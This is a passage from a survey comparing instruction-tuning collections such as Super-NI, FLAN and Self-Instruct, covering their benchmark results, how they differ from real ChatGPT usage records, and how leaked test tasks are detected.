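Wang, Kordi and colleagues tested their data in two ways. The first test was Super-NI, with only the task definition in the prompt. The second used 252 instructions they wrote for things people might want from a model, such as help with email, social media, entertainment or programming. The instruction writers also rated the responses. The counts below come from Wang's (2025) dissertation, *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models*, which covers the same experiment. Every model is a version of GPT-3.

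| Training data | Super-NI (ROUGE-L) | Satisfying responses, out of 252 | Satisfying or with minor flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 0 | 1 |
| T0 data | 37.9 | 44 | 75 |
| Super-NI | 49.5 | 74 | 104 |
| Self-Instruct | 39.9 | 112 | 161 |
| Self-Instruct and Super-NI | 51.6 | 83 | 137 |
| OpenAI's data (first InstructGPT) | 40.8 | 128 | 173 |

The two models trained on Super-NI data score highest on the Super-NI test but give fewer satisfying responses than the Self-Instruct model and InstructGPT. Adding Super-NI to the Self-Instruct data raised the Super-NI score by 11.7 points but cut the number of satisfying responses from 112 to 83. Both results come from the same two models, so they are some of the clearest evidence that a higher Super-NI score can go with less helpful responses to users.

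GPT-3 scored 45.0 with two worked examples in the prompt but 6.8 without them, because without them it usually wrote irrelevant or repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point.

The ratings have some limitations. Agreement between raters was moderate, and the researchers and their labmates wrote both the seed tasks and the test, so the two may be similar in style. A shared style could explain some of why a model trained on the 175 seed tasks alone did slightly better than the model trained on 50,000 Super-NI instances, despite having far less data. The first gave satisfying responses to 31% of the instructions and the second to 29%. *REFINE-AF* used the same 252 instructions in 2025, and again the researchers rated the responses themselves.

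### Twelve open datasets

By 2023, many more instruction-tuning datasets were publicly available. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each of 12 datasets. They measured open-ended performance with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's response with one from a late version of InstructGPT. The test has 805 requests, including the 252 from Self-Instruct.

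The table covers eight of the datasets. Open Assistant contains conversations that volunteers wrote, and ShareGPT contains conversations that users had with chatbots and then shared. GPT4-Alpaca contains GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's instructions. TyDiQA tests reading comprehension in 11 languages, and GSM is a set of grade-school math problems.

| Training data | Answer length (Super-NI = 1) | MMLU | TyDiQA | GSM | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval wins |
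|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.3 | 43.2 | 14.5 | 39.3 | – |
| Super-NI | 1 | 49.7 | 50.2 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.2% |
| Flan 2022 | 0.8 | 50.6 | 47.2 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 3.2% |
| Self-Instruct | 0.8 | 30.4 | 41.3 | 11.0 | 30.7 | 5.0% |
| Unnatural Instructions | 0.6 | 46.4 | 40.9 | 8.0 | 33.7 | 8.4% |
| Alpaca | 1.7 | 45.0 | 31.1 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 21.9% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 4.2 | 46.9 | 23.5 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 63.1% |
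| Open Assistant | 5.5 | 43.3 | 33.4 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 58.1% |
| ShareGPT | 9.2 | 49.3 | 30.5 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 70.5% |

Flan 2022 has the highest MMLU score and the lowest share of AlpacaEval wins. However, ShareGPT is only 1.3 points behind it on MMLU and well ahead of it on GSM. Task collections have a clear lead on only one academic benchmark, TyDiQA, where the model finds an answer in a passage, much as it does in many of their training tasks.

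Training on Super-NI also hurt LLaMA's reasoning. Its score fell from 39.3 to 4.5 on BIG-Bench Hard and from 14.5 to 4.0 on GSM. Both tests use prompts with examples that work through a problem step by step. Wang, Ivison and colleagues suggest that training on data without such reasoning makes a model partly lose the ability to do it. A model that has learned to reply with a label or a phrase may also answer without working through the steps.

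Combining datasets avoided most of these problems. Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained their Tülu models on seven datasets, including 100,000 examples from Flan 2022, chain-of-thought examples, Open Assistant and ShareGPT. They did not add Super-NI separately because Flan 2022 already contains most of it. The 13-billion-parameter Tülu scored 49.3 on MMLU, 45.6 on TyDiQA and 40.5 on GSM, and won 56.5% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. It had the highest average of any model they built on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, but the one trained on ShareGPT alone won more AlpacaEval comparisons.

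### Why task collections do badly in conversation

Short answers are the most obvious explanation. Four datasets in the table have answers no longer than Super-NI's, and the models trained on them all won less than 9% of their comparisons, even though two of the four are model-written datasets with varied instructions. Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca are a closer comparison because they use the same instructions. GPT-4's answers are about two and a half times as long, and the model trained on them won almost three times as often. But GPT-4 also wrote much better than the model that generated Alpaca's answers, so the gain could come from better answers as well as longer ones.

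Answer length can't fully explain the differences. The chain-of-thought dataset and Baize, a set of ChatGPT-generated conversations, have answers of almost equal length, but the model trained on chain-of-thought examples won 6.0% of its comparisons and the one trained on Baize won 21.9%. The ratings of the 252 instructions also suggest that task type has an effect separate from length. Self-Instruct's answers are slightly shorter than Super-NI's, yet GPT-3 gave 112 satisfying responses after training on Self-Instruct and 74 after training on Super-NI.

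Results also depend on what the judges favor. In the Tülu experiments, the correlation between a model's AlpacaEval wins and the average number of different tokens in its responses was 0.96. Wang, Ivison and colleagues doubt that token counts alone explain GPT-4's choices, but they warn that its preferences may hide differences in ability. They also had 18 researchers and students judge whether individual responses were acceptable, meaning that they met the request without serious errors or repetition. A model with 65 billion parameters, trained only on human-written data that included Flan 2022, gave acceptable responses more often than Tülu with 7 billion. Yet when GPT-4 was the judge, the smaller Tülu won 48.6% of its comparisons and the larger model won 43.4%. GPT-4 evidently favored something other than acceptability, plausibly style.

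Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Instruction Mixing for Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, divided these qualities into finer categories. They trained LLaMA-2 models on 20,000 examples each from P3, Alpaca and a programming dataset, alone and in combination, and used GPT-4 to score the responses on eight qualities. The table shows some of the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, on a scale from 0 to 100.

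| Training data | Logical correctness | Factuality | Completeness | Insightfulness | Readability | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | 47.2 | 40.0 | 29.0 | 30.4 | 64.4 | 45.8 |
| Alpaca | 47.6 | 55.4 | 48.0 | 50.4 | 88.0 | 60.6 |
| P3 and Alpaca | 48.4 | 51.4 | 45.0 | 46.0 | 84.2 | 58.2 |

P3 scored about the same as Alpaca on logical correctness but much lower on completeness and insightfulness, as one would expect from a model that gives bare answers. Its low factuality score is harder to explain by brevity, unless GPT-4 marked answers down for containing few facts.

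Adding P3 lowered the average for both model sizes, whether the mixture contained Alpaca, the programming data or both. Adding it to Alpaca did not change the average on six academic benchmarks, which stayed at 56.9 for the smaller model and 61.0 for the larger one. Someone who already has general-purpose data may therefore gain little from a task collection, though this experiment used only 20,000 P3 examples.

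All three explanations have some support. The judges' preference for longer responses probably makes the gap look larger than it is, but it can't account for all of it, because raters found most of the Super-NI model's responses to the 252 instructions unsatisfactory even without comparing two responses side by side. Preferring fuller answers also isn't always a bias, since a person who asks for advice usually needs more than a phrase.

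### Training on logged requests

Developers of open models have drawn different conclusions from these results. The Tülu mixture kept a sample of Flan 2022, while the developers of GPT4All, another open model from 2023, left out P3, apparently to make the model better at conversation. More recent recipes also use records of real conversations. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) describes the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2, an open model from 2024, as a mixture of recent datasets such as WildChat, which contains users' conversations with OpenAI models.

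Ma and colleagues built their own dataset from a million logged conversations between people and chatbots. They removed conversations flagged as toxic, took each user's first message and deleted duplicates, which left 453,889 instructions. Two open models, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 27 billion, then wrote new answers to these instructions. To test the data, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 scored its replies from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations.

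| Instructions | Answers | Examples | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged from users | Best original answer in the logs | Not given | 4.15 |
| Logged from users | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 453,055 | 6.82 |
| Logged from users | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 49,052 | 6.20 |
| Written by a model | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 49,052 | 5.61 |

With the same answering model and number of examples, users' instructions led to scores 0.59 points higher than model-written ones. The comparison isn't quite even, because Ma and colleagues picked the highest-rated tenth of their own data. Replacing the original answers had a much larger effect, 2.67 points, with instructions from the same logs. As with Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca, the quality of the answers seems to matter more on this kind of test than the source of the instructions. The comparison didn't include FLAN, P3 or Super-NI, so it can't show how much worse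 those would have done.

### New experiments on FLAN and Super-NI

Researchers still use the old collections to study training data. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) looked for properties that make a single example useful. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on samples of FLAN and Super-NI. For each property, they sorted the examples, split them into three groups with the same total number of tokens, and trained a separate model on each group.

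The best predictor was the ratio of answer length to prompt length. Models trained on examples with a high ratio were better at predicting the held-out answers. Similarity in meaning between prompt and answer sometimes looked just as good, but on FLAN its advantage depended largely on which group contained the examples with long answers.

This supports the idea that short answers make task collections less useful for training, even when the measure doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. In this kind of fine-tuning, the model learns mainly by predicting the answer, so a long passage followed by "yes" uses many tokens but teaches very little. The measurement may explain part of the result. A score for predicting held-out text normally averages over tokens, so long answers count most, which favors a model trained on long answers. When another model judged the written responses, the high-ratio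 groups ranked near the top for both models and both datasets, but the differences were small and uncertain. Each result also comes from a single training run.

Reinforcement learning changes the value of a short answer, because a program can check it easily. That is what made Super-NI useful for SUPERNOVA.

Another possible use is mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which developers mix specialized data into ordinary web text. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) pretrained models with up to 1 billion parameters and switched to a different data mixture partway through. They then fine-tuned the models on four datasets and measured the loss, which is lower when a model predicts the correct text better. The table shows how each mixture changed the largest model's final loss, compared with web text throughout.

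| Mid-training data | Share of the mixture | Python code | Math problems | General requests | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 20% | −0.286 | −0.015 | −0.001 | +0.015 |
| Math | 12% | 0.000 | −0.091 | −0.006 | +0.018 |
| FLAN | 5% | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.002 |
| General knowledge and dialogue | 20% | 0.000 | +0.001 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

FLAN made almost no difference, even for general requests and science questions, which are closer to its content than code is. Its small share of the mixture might explain this, although the general-knowledge data had four times that share and did no better. Liu and colleagues found that mid-training helps most when its data resembles the fine-tuning data much more closely than ordinary web text does. Code and math use very different vocabulary from web text, while FLAN is mostly ordinary prose.

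The result seems to conflict with an earlier finding by Longpre and colleagues, who fine-tuned T5 and Flan-T5 (the version trained on Flan 2022) on single tasks and found that Flan-T5 learned faster and reached higher accuracy. But Flan-T5 had already had a full stage of instruction tuning, and the later tasks were standard language-processing datasets similar to those in the collection. Liu and colleagues used a small amount of FLAN, small models and mostly different targets. They also measured loss instead of the quality of responses, so their experiment leaves open whether more FLAN data at this stage would make a larger model better at following instructions.

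## What the collections cover and what users ask for

Training only on task collections prepares a model poorly for open-ended requests, which matters more if people make such requests often. Researchers and AI companies have published several large records of real use, and the requests in them differ a great deal from the tasks in the collections, although some of the difference comes from how each study categorizes requests.

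### What Super-NI contains

Super-NI's 76 task types vary widely in size. Kadasi and colleagues list the number of tasks and instances for the 20 types in their NI-20 data. The table shows ten of these types, with their shares of the whole collection (1,616 tasks and about 5.02 million instances).

| Type | Tasks | Share of tasks | Instances | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 394 | 24.4% | 1,182,213 | 23.6% |
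| Question answering | 207 | 12.8% | 470,108 | 9.4% |
| Program execution | 90 | 5.6% | 433,157 | 8.6% |
| Question generation | 83 | 5.1% | 230,103 | 4.6% |
| Sentiment analysis | 75 | 4.6% | 253,432 | 5.0% |
| Text categorization | 46 | 2.8% | 154,556 | 3.1% |
| Text matching | 43 | 2.7% | 173,171 | 3.5% |
| Toxic language detection | 40 | 2.5% | 115,584 | 2.3% |
| Information extraction | 34 | 2.1% | 91,850 | 1.8% |
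| Summarization | 16 | 1.0% | 59,200 | 1.2% |
| The other ten types in the count | 201 | 12.4% | 835,623 | 16.6% |
| The remaining 56 types | 387 | 23.9% | About 1.02 million | 20.3% |

Translation makes up about a quarter of the collection on either measure, while the 56 types outside the count have only about seven tasks each. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Super-NI under-represents this long tail, and consider this under-representation an obstacle to building general-purpose models. They also acknowledge skews toward English and short answers. The collection contains only text, and they suggest extending it to images and speech.

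If one counts tokens instead, the ranking changes and question answering comes first with 106 million, ahead of translation with 73 million, because many questions come with a passage. Summarization has only 16 tasks, but its 43 million tokens exceed the 35 million for the 90 program-execution tasks.

About 64% of the tasks are entirely in English. The 394 translation tasks probably make up around two thirds of the other 576, since translation nearly always involves another language. That leaves roughly 180 tasks that use another language for something other than translation. By contrast, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active ChatGPT users mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Practice at translating single sentences only partly prepares a model to write, for example, a cover letter in Portuguese.

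### Records of real requests

The InstructGPT prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers, are the oldest of these records. Wang and colleagues report 14,378 prompts in ten broad types. More than half of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

Two public logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, originally contained about a million conversations each, which people had through special websites instead of the standard ChatGPT interface. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, note that this skews both logs toward technical users. WildChat has since grown, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 4.8 million of its conversations in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*. The logs are useful for studying what requests look like because anyone can read their text, but they are a poor basis for estimating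 how common each kind of request is.

*The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Siru Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users of a browser extension chose to upload. The researchers split about 51,000 conversations into 94,145 shorter pieces. GPT-4 then wrote a free-form description of the task in each piece, which produced 13,783 different labels, and the researchers merged similar ones such as "cooking tips" and "recipe suggestions". Three graduate students checked 100 of the labels and found none entirely wrong, but the average score of 1.76 out of 2 means that some were only partly right.

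Writing assistance made up 21.3% of the ShareGPT requests and coding 19.9%. Nearly a quarter fell into six other kinds of task that Siru Ouyang and colleagues considered overlooked in NLP research: analysis (7.3%), evaluation (4%), discussion (3.8%), advice (3%), planning (2.7%) and design (2.5%).

For comparison, they examined 2,911 English text datasets on Hugging Face. More than two thirds were for question answering or text classification, and over 80% took their text from Wikipedia or news. This supports Wang and colleagues' suggestion that Super-NI's short answers reflect what was available in the field.

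In 2025, OpenAI published a much larger study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, which has the same main title as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's later paper, *How People Use ChatGPT*. According to Sherwood News' *Here's how people are actually using ChatGPT*, the study drew on a random sample of about a million messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025. All came from logged-in adults who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. Language models labeled the messages.

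According to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary, practical guidance accounted for 29% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025, and seeking information and writing for 24% each. Writing had fallen from 36%, while seeking information had risen from 14%. Tutoring, which OpenAI counts as practical guidance, made up about 10%, and computer programming 4.2%. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* puts practical guidance at 28.3%, but that figure covers the whole sampling period. It also reports that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from about half in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

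OpenAI now updates this data regularly under the name Signals. The latest release, *Signals individual data* (2026), covers messages up to September 2026. In August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that practical guidance, writing and seeking information were still the most common uses. The fastest-growing use was creating, analyzing or finding images and other media, which had reached 7.8% of messages.

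Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected their data without OpenAI's help by paying 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. These contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. The researchers borrowed three labels from Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. By these labels, 20.8% of the conversations were for work, 19.6% were for coursework, and the rest were personal.

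The donated conversations looked much like OpenAI's own data when they were sorted into the company's topic categories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella then used a program to group conversations by similar text instead of fixed categories, which revealed more local differences. Health was the largest group in India (8.0% of conversations) and Brazil (9.2%), while translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan (7.2%).

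### Work delegated to agents

These records contain little of the work that people delegate to agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. Signals excludes business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use.

The nearest available measure of delegation to agents is a label for the kind of help a person wants. In "asking" messages, people seek information or advice. In "doing" messages, they want the model to produce something or perform a task, and in "expressing" messages, they do neither. In the 2025 study, 40% of messages were "doing". OpenAI reported in August 2026 that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. But a request to make an email more formal also counts as "doing", so the label doesn't measure delegation itself.

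OpenAI describes these results as a move from asking to doing, but they compare work with other use and don't show a change over time. Among the 449 people whose donated histories were long enough, the share of "doing" conversations fell by 3 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three. Many of these people are students or do small paid jobs online, so office workers could have changed their habits differently. The data also ends in February 2026 and can't reflect products released later.

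### The shares side by side

The table compares Super-NI with the four records that have a breakdown by purpose. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Purpose | Super-NI | InstructGPT prompts | ShareGPT | ChatGPT, June 2025 | Donated histories | Where the categories don't match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating | 24% | – | – | Part of writing | Part of writing | OpenAI's categories count translation as writing |
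| Answering questions | 13% | 18%, including classification | – | 24% | 22.0% | OpenAI's "seeking information" also covers products and recipes |
| Classifying a text | 16% | Part of the 18% | – | – | – | Super-NI's figure combines six types; OpenAI has no such category |
| Writing and editing | 3% | 57%, including brainstorming | 21.3% | 24% | 21.5% | Super-NI's figure covers only summaries, titles and sentence composition |
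| Advice and guidance | None found | – | 3% advice, 2.7% planning | 29% | 28.8% | OpenAI's "practical guidance" includes tutoring, health and creative ideas |
| Programming | 6% | – | 19.9% | 4.2% | 8.5% | Super-NI's tasks mostly involve carrying out short procedures, such as reversing a list; the donated figure covers all technical help |
| Images and other media | None | – | – | 7.8% (spring 2026) | – | Super-NI has only text |

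Even where the categories match, the percentages are based on different units. Super-NI counts tasks, and a single dataset could have become one task or several. OpenAI counts messages, while Roy Chowdhury and Garimella count conversations. If someone asks for an email in one message, then starts a new conversation and sends nine messages about a faulty program, programming makes up 90% of the messages but 50% of the conversations.

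The largest gap is in advice and guidance, and changing the categories wouldn't remove it. About 29% of messages to ChatGPT fall under practical guidance, but none of the Super-NI task types counted here is devoted to it. The gap in writing is also large, though smaller than the table suggests, because Super-NI has other tasks that involve writing, such as its 83 question-generation tasks. Its test set also includes grammar correction and question rewriting, which resemble the editing that makes up much of OpenAI's writing category.

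### Five requests from the logs

The next table compares five logged requests with 30 of Super-NI's task types. These include the 20 types that Kadasi and colleagues counted and the 12 test categories; two types are on both lists. The 30 types contain more than four fifths of the tasks. The first four requests come from Siru Ouyang and colleagues, and the fifth comes from Roy Chowdhury and Garimella.

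| Request | Nearest type in Super-NI | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Plan a family road trip from London to Nice and then to Calais in an electric car | None | No |
| Suggest logos for "StartUpScout", then more like one of them, then details of a favorite | Title generation | Very weak: both call for a short idea that suits a subject |
| Analyze how Robert Frost uses metaphor in "The Road Not Taken" | Question answering | Partial: there is a clear question, but many good answers |
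| Grade résumés out of 100 by a set of rules, with the points and reasons in a table | Text categorization | Partial: both judge a text by stated criteria |
| After a list of symptoms, explain what a newly prescribed medicine does | Question answering | Good for the final question, but not for relating the answer to the symptoms |

These examples make the overlap look smaller than it is. Siru Ouyang and colleagues chose the first four to illustrate tasks that research had overlooked. A random sample of requests would include some that match the collections' tasks well, such as translating a paragraph or correcting its grammar.

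### What the collections leave out

Super-NI has no conversations in which a user replies to the model's answer, although some inputs contain a dialogue between other people. The second and third messages about the StartUpScout logo make sense only with the model's earlier suggestions, so separate instances couldn't represent them.

Scoring such replies would also be difficult. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional scriptwriters to write everyday dialogues, averaging about 11 turns. Language models then wrote alternative versions of individual turns, which people rated. Neither traditional automatic measures nor single language models used as judges agreed reliably with these ratings. Because the dialogues were scripted, they do not show how people talk to chatbots.

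Users also often leave out part of what they want. Li and colleagues selected 12,000 WildChat conversations in which a follow-up message showed what the user had expected from the first answer. They found an average of 2.91 such expectations per conversation. Given only the first message and up to ten guesses, even the best model identified only a limited share of them. The selection favored conversations with something left unsaid, so these figures don't show how often this happens. Super-NI's instructions, by contrast, are meant to be complete, so they can't test whether a model would notice a missing detail or ask about it.

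Sometimes personal details determine what a request means. One donated conversation from Brazil begins with a Bible verse and a request to explain it. The user then describes preparing for a religious role that a health condition makes difficult. Explaining only the verse would be accurate but would not address why the user asked.

Advice and plans are hard to include in a collection when a program has to score the answers, because two equally good travel plans may share few words.

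The answers in the collections are also much shorter. Super-NI's average about six words, and Wang and colleagues stopped GPT-3 and InstructGPT after 128 tokens in their tests, which is less than a hundred words of ordinary English and too little for a two-week itinerary with charging stops. The prompts differ less in length. The first user messages in Li and colleagues' selection averaged 366 tokens, roughly similar to a Super-NI definition and input combined.

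Many requests contain several constraints. One user is planning a road trip that starts on April 3, stops in Nice for about three days from April 9 or 10, and arrives in Calais on April 15 or 16. The user wants to drive no more than five hours a day and needs to charge the car on the way. Super-NI's definitions can also contain several rules, but these usually stay the same for every instance of a task, and ROUGE-L can't check them one by one.

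Super-NI tasks supply everything in text, and the model can't use tools to search the web, open a file or run a program. But a good answer about the road trip depends on where the charging stations are now, and the person who wanted help with résumés expected the model to read examples at a web address. Siru Ouyang and colleagues noted such needs in 2023, including restaurant recommendations that change with online ratings.

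Other tests have similar gaps. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) recorded which concepts became active inside a model as it processed ten common benchmarks. A small number of concepts dominated, and some of the least covered concerned the model's behavior toward its user, such as keeping professional boundaries when asked to play a role.

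### What usage records can't show

The largest records leave out many people. OpenAI's data excludes users who gave an age under 18 and those who opted out of training, according to its introduction to Signals (OpenAI, 2026). The data therefore probably under-represents teenagers' homework and requests from people who are especially careful about privacy. The donated histories have different gaps. Everyone in that sample does paid jobs online, two thirds are men, and the median age ranges from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil.

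These differences can greatly change the results. Coding makes up about a fifth of ShareGPT but only 4.2% of messages in OpenAI's study. The ShareGPT figure comes from people who installed an extension and chose to share a conversation, which programmers may have done more often than others. A test designed to match ShareGPT would probably include far too much programming for ordinary ChatGPT users, though perhaps not for business customers.

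Sampling error matters much less than mistakes in labeling. Signals began with samples of 100,000 messages a month, which gives a share of 29% a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points. OpenAI also adds a little random noise to protect privacy. Labeling mistakes could easily be larger, and a bigger sample wouldn't reduce them.

Two studies can also get similar results because they share a method. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used OpenAI's categories and an OpenAI model to label their conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) applies OpenAI's categories to Australian users in WildChat. If a category groups together uses that differ in important ways, the difference won't show up in any of the three studies. "Practical guidance", for instance, can include a question about symptoms, an exercise plan and a math lesson.

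Studies can still define the same label differently. OpenAI labels a message "expressing" when the user requests nothing. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella define the category as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, and about a fifth of conversations fell into it by the end of the period they studied. One of them read 400 of these conversations and found a request for information, advice or a task in nearly all of them, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of conversations have no task. When messages are instead classified by topic, relationships and personal reflection account for only 1.9% of them, according to *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, a co-author's post about OpenAI's 2025 study.

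People also adapt their requests to what a model can do. The share of messages about images and other media rose after OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026, but people presumably wanted pictures before then. A request may be rare because users don't need it, or because they have learned that the model does it badly. A test based only on common requests could miss the abilities that most need improvement.

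How often people make a request also doesn't indicate how much the answer matters. A question about a prescribed medicine and a question about a celebrity each count as one message, but a wrong answer to the first could do far more harm.

### The case for narrow tasks

Some people want the kind of task found in Super-NI. OpenAI's instructions for labeling messages include the example "Extract companies, people, and dates from this text into CSV". This is information extraction, which accounts for 34 tasks in Super-NI. Signals has no separate topic category for extraction or classification, so the published shares can't show how often people ask for either one.

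Businesses may use these skills more than individual users do. A company could have a model sort every customer complaint by subject or copy the date and amount from every invoice. Signals would not include this work if it ran through a business account. The company could apply one instruction to millions of inputs, much as Super-NI pairs a fixed task definition with many instances, so the collection may resemble automated office work more than it resembles ChatGPT conversations.

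Larger requests also require narrow skills. To grade a résumé, a model has to find the relevant sections, compare each with the rules and add up the points. To plan the road trip, it has to extract the dates and calculate driving times. A model that often fails at extraction will probably make mistakes in both, and a test of extraction alone can reveal the cause more clearly than a low score on the whole task.

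However, a model that can do each step may still fail at the whole request. Each Super-NI definition specifies the operation to perform. The person planning a road trip doesn't ask the model to extract dates or add up hours, so the model has to work out that these steps are necessary, do them in a sensible order and change the plan if one of them shows that it won't work. A high score on extraction is good evidence that a model can extract information when told to, but it doesn't measure these other abilities.

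## Use as a test set today

Researchers who study training methods still test models on Super-NI, but two 2026 papers use small subsets of it instead of the official 119 English tasks. Companies that release new models report results on other tests, which are closer to what users ask for.

### Small slices of Super-NI

Isonuma, Mori and Sakata (2023), in *Differentiable Instruction Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization*, used the full English split to test whether a program could improve on human-written training instructions. They added trainable numbers to each task definition and adjusted them so that a T5 model with 220 million parameters did better on 42 tasks set aside from the 757 training tasks. They then tested the model on 100 instances of each of the 119 test tasks, with only the definition in the prompt. It scored 35.0 on ROUGE-L, compared with 33.8 after training on the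 definitions alone. Anyone who uses the same split and prompt can compare a new result with these two scores.

The slices from 2026 have fewer tasks and other ways of scoring:

| Study | Test tasks | Fine-tuning before the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isonuma and colleagues | 119 | Other tasks | ROUGE-L |
| *Decomposing the Basic Abilities* | 15 | The same 15 tasks, other instances | Average of ROUGE-L on 12 tasks and accuracy on 3 |
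| *SkillSmith* | 10 | Other tasks, and in some tests the target task too | Rating based on the probability of the stored answer |

*Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* studies interference, where training on one task makes a model worse at another. The researchers took three tasks from each of five types and trained on up to 1,000 instances of each task, either all together or one task after another. Their test set has 1,197 instances, with 100 for most tasks but 16 for one dialogue task. Since every task counts equally, each of those 16 has as much weight as about six instances of a larger task.

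The next table gives results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, after it trained on the 15 tasks in one order with the paper's new method. Each score averages three tasks.

| Type of task | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Accuracy | 75.3 |
| Information extraction | ROUGE-L | 73.1 |
| Question answering | ROUGE-L | 68.3 |
| Summarization | ROUGE-L | 22.1 |
| Dialogue generation | ROUGE-L | 11.0 |
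| All 15 tasks | Both | 50.0 |

Dropping the summarization and dialogue tasks would raise the same model's overall score from 50 to 72. Scores from different subsets of tasks therefore can't be compared with each other, or with the 35.0 on the official split.

Little of the score in the same run came from the training. After training on the first task, a set of science questions, the model already averaged 48.9 across all 15. Training on the other 14 added only about one point, partly because the model forgot some of what it learned. For example, its accuracy on classifying emotions rose from 43% to 73% when it trained on that task, then fell to 56% by the end. The researchers also started from instruction-tuned models. The slice is a reasonable way to compare methods for limiting forgetting, but it doesn't test new tasks.

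*SkillSmith* uses 875 Super-NI tasks and holds out ten for testing. It explores whether a model can build a skill for a new task from stored skills for two related tasks. Each stored skill is a block of trained numbers that goes before the prompt of Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter model that otherwise stays unchanged.

They didn't score written answers. They measured the probability that Gemma gave to each stored answer and counted how often each method beat each of the others across the ten tasks. From these win rates they calculated Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If two methods have ratings R_i and R_j, then

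expected share of tasks on which i beats j = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time. The rating doesn't reflect the size of each win, and its value depends on which other methods are in the comparison. With only ten tasks, a method with no real advantage over another would still win at least seven about 17% of the time.

The researchers also built a new test from Super-NI. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro combine pairs of Super-NI tasks into about 21,000 composite tasks, each of which needs skills from both originals. They then grouped the composite test tasks by whether training had included other composites made from the same originals. Their method had the highest rating even when training had included no such composites, though each group had only five test tasks.

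### Leaked test tasks

Super-NI's official test set works only if the test tasks are new to the model. Flan 2022 contains 1,556 Super-NI tasks by its makers' count. If these all come from the original 1,616, Flan 2022 omits only 60, so it must include at least 94 of the 154 official test tasks, and perhaps all of them.

Some developers disclose using this data. Google trained Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2 on it, the Tülu models were trained on 100,000 of its examples, and the Allen Institute for AI lists Flan data in its published mixtures for OLMo 2. Even a sample can cover most of the tasks. If Tülu's sample kept the collection's weights, about 25,000 of the 100,000 examples came from Super-NI, or roughly 16 per task. Tk-Instruct has a lower risk of contamination because its developers removed the test tasks before instruction tuning.

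A model can also learn from a collection's source datasets without training on the collection itself. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes 3.5 million multiple-choice questions for pretraining. Other models wrote these from seed questions, some of which came from OpenBookQA and the reading-comprehension dataset RACE. OpenBookQA is also in FLAN, so a FLAN task based on it would not be entirely new to Nemotron, even if its training data contained no FLAN examples.

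### Matching word sequences

Developers usually look for leaked test items by matching n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. A program lists every n-gram in a test question and calculates

overlap = n-grams of the question that also appear in the training text / all n-grams of the question

A 20-word question has 13 sequences of eight words. If the training text contains an exact copy, the overlap is 100%. If the copy differs only in the tenth word, eight of the 13 sequences no longer match and the overlap falls to 38%. If it differs in the seventh and fourteenth words, the overlap is zero, although 18 of the 20 words are the same. Shorter sequences would catch this copy, but they would also produce more accidental matches.

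NVIDIA therefore added two further checks for its next model, as *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) explains. The program first removes text that recurs throughout a dataset, such as template wording. It then looks for training examples that share n-grams with a test question or have a similar meaning. Another language model judges whether each flagged example copies the test question, paraphrases it, or gives away the answer or method. The program removes severely contaminated examples.

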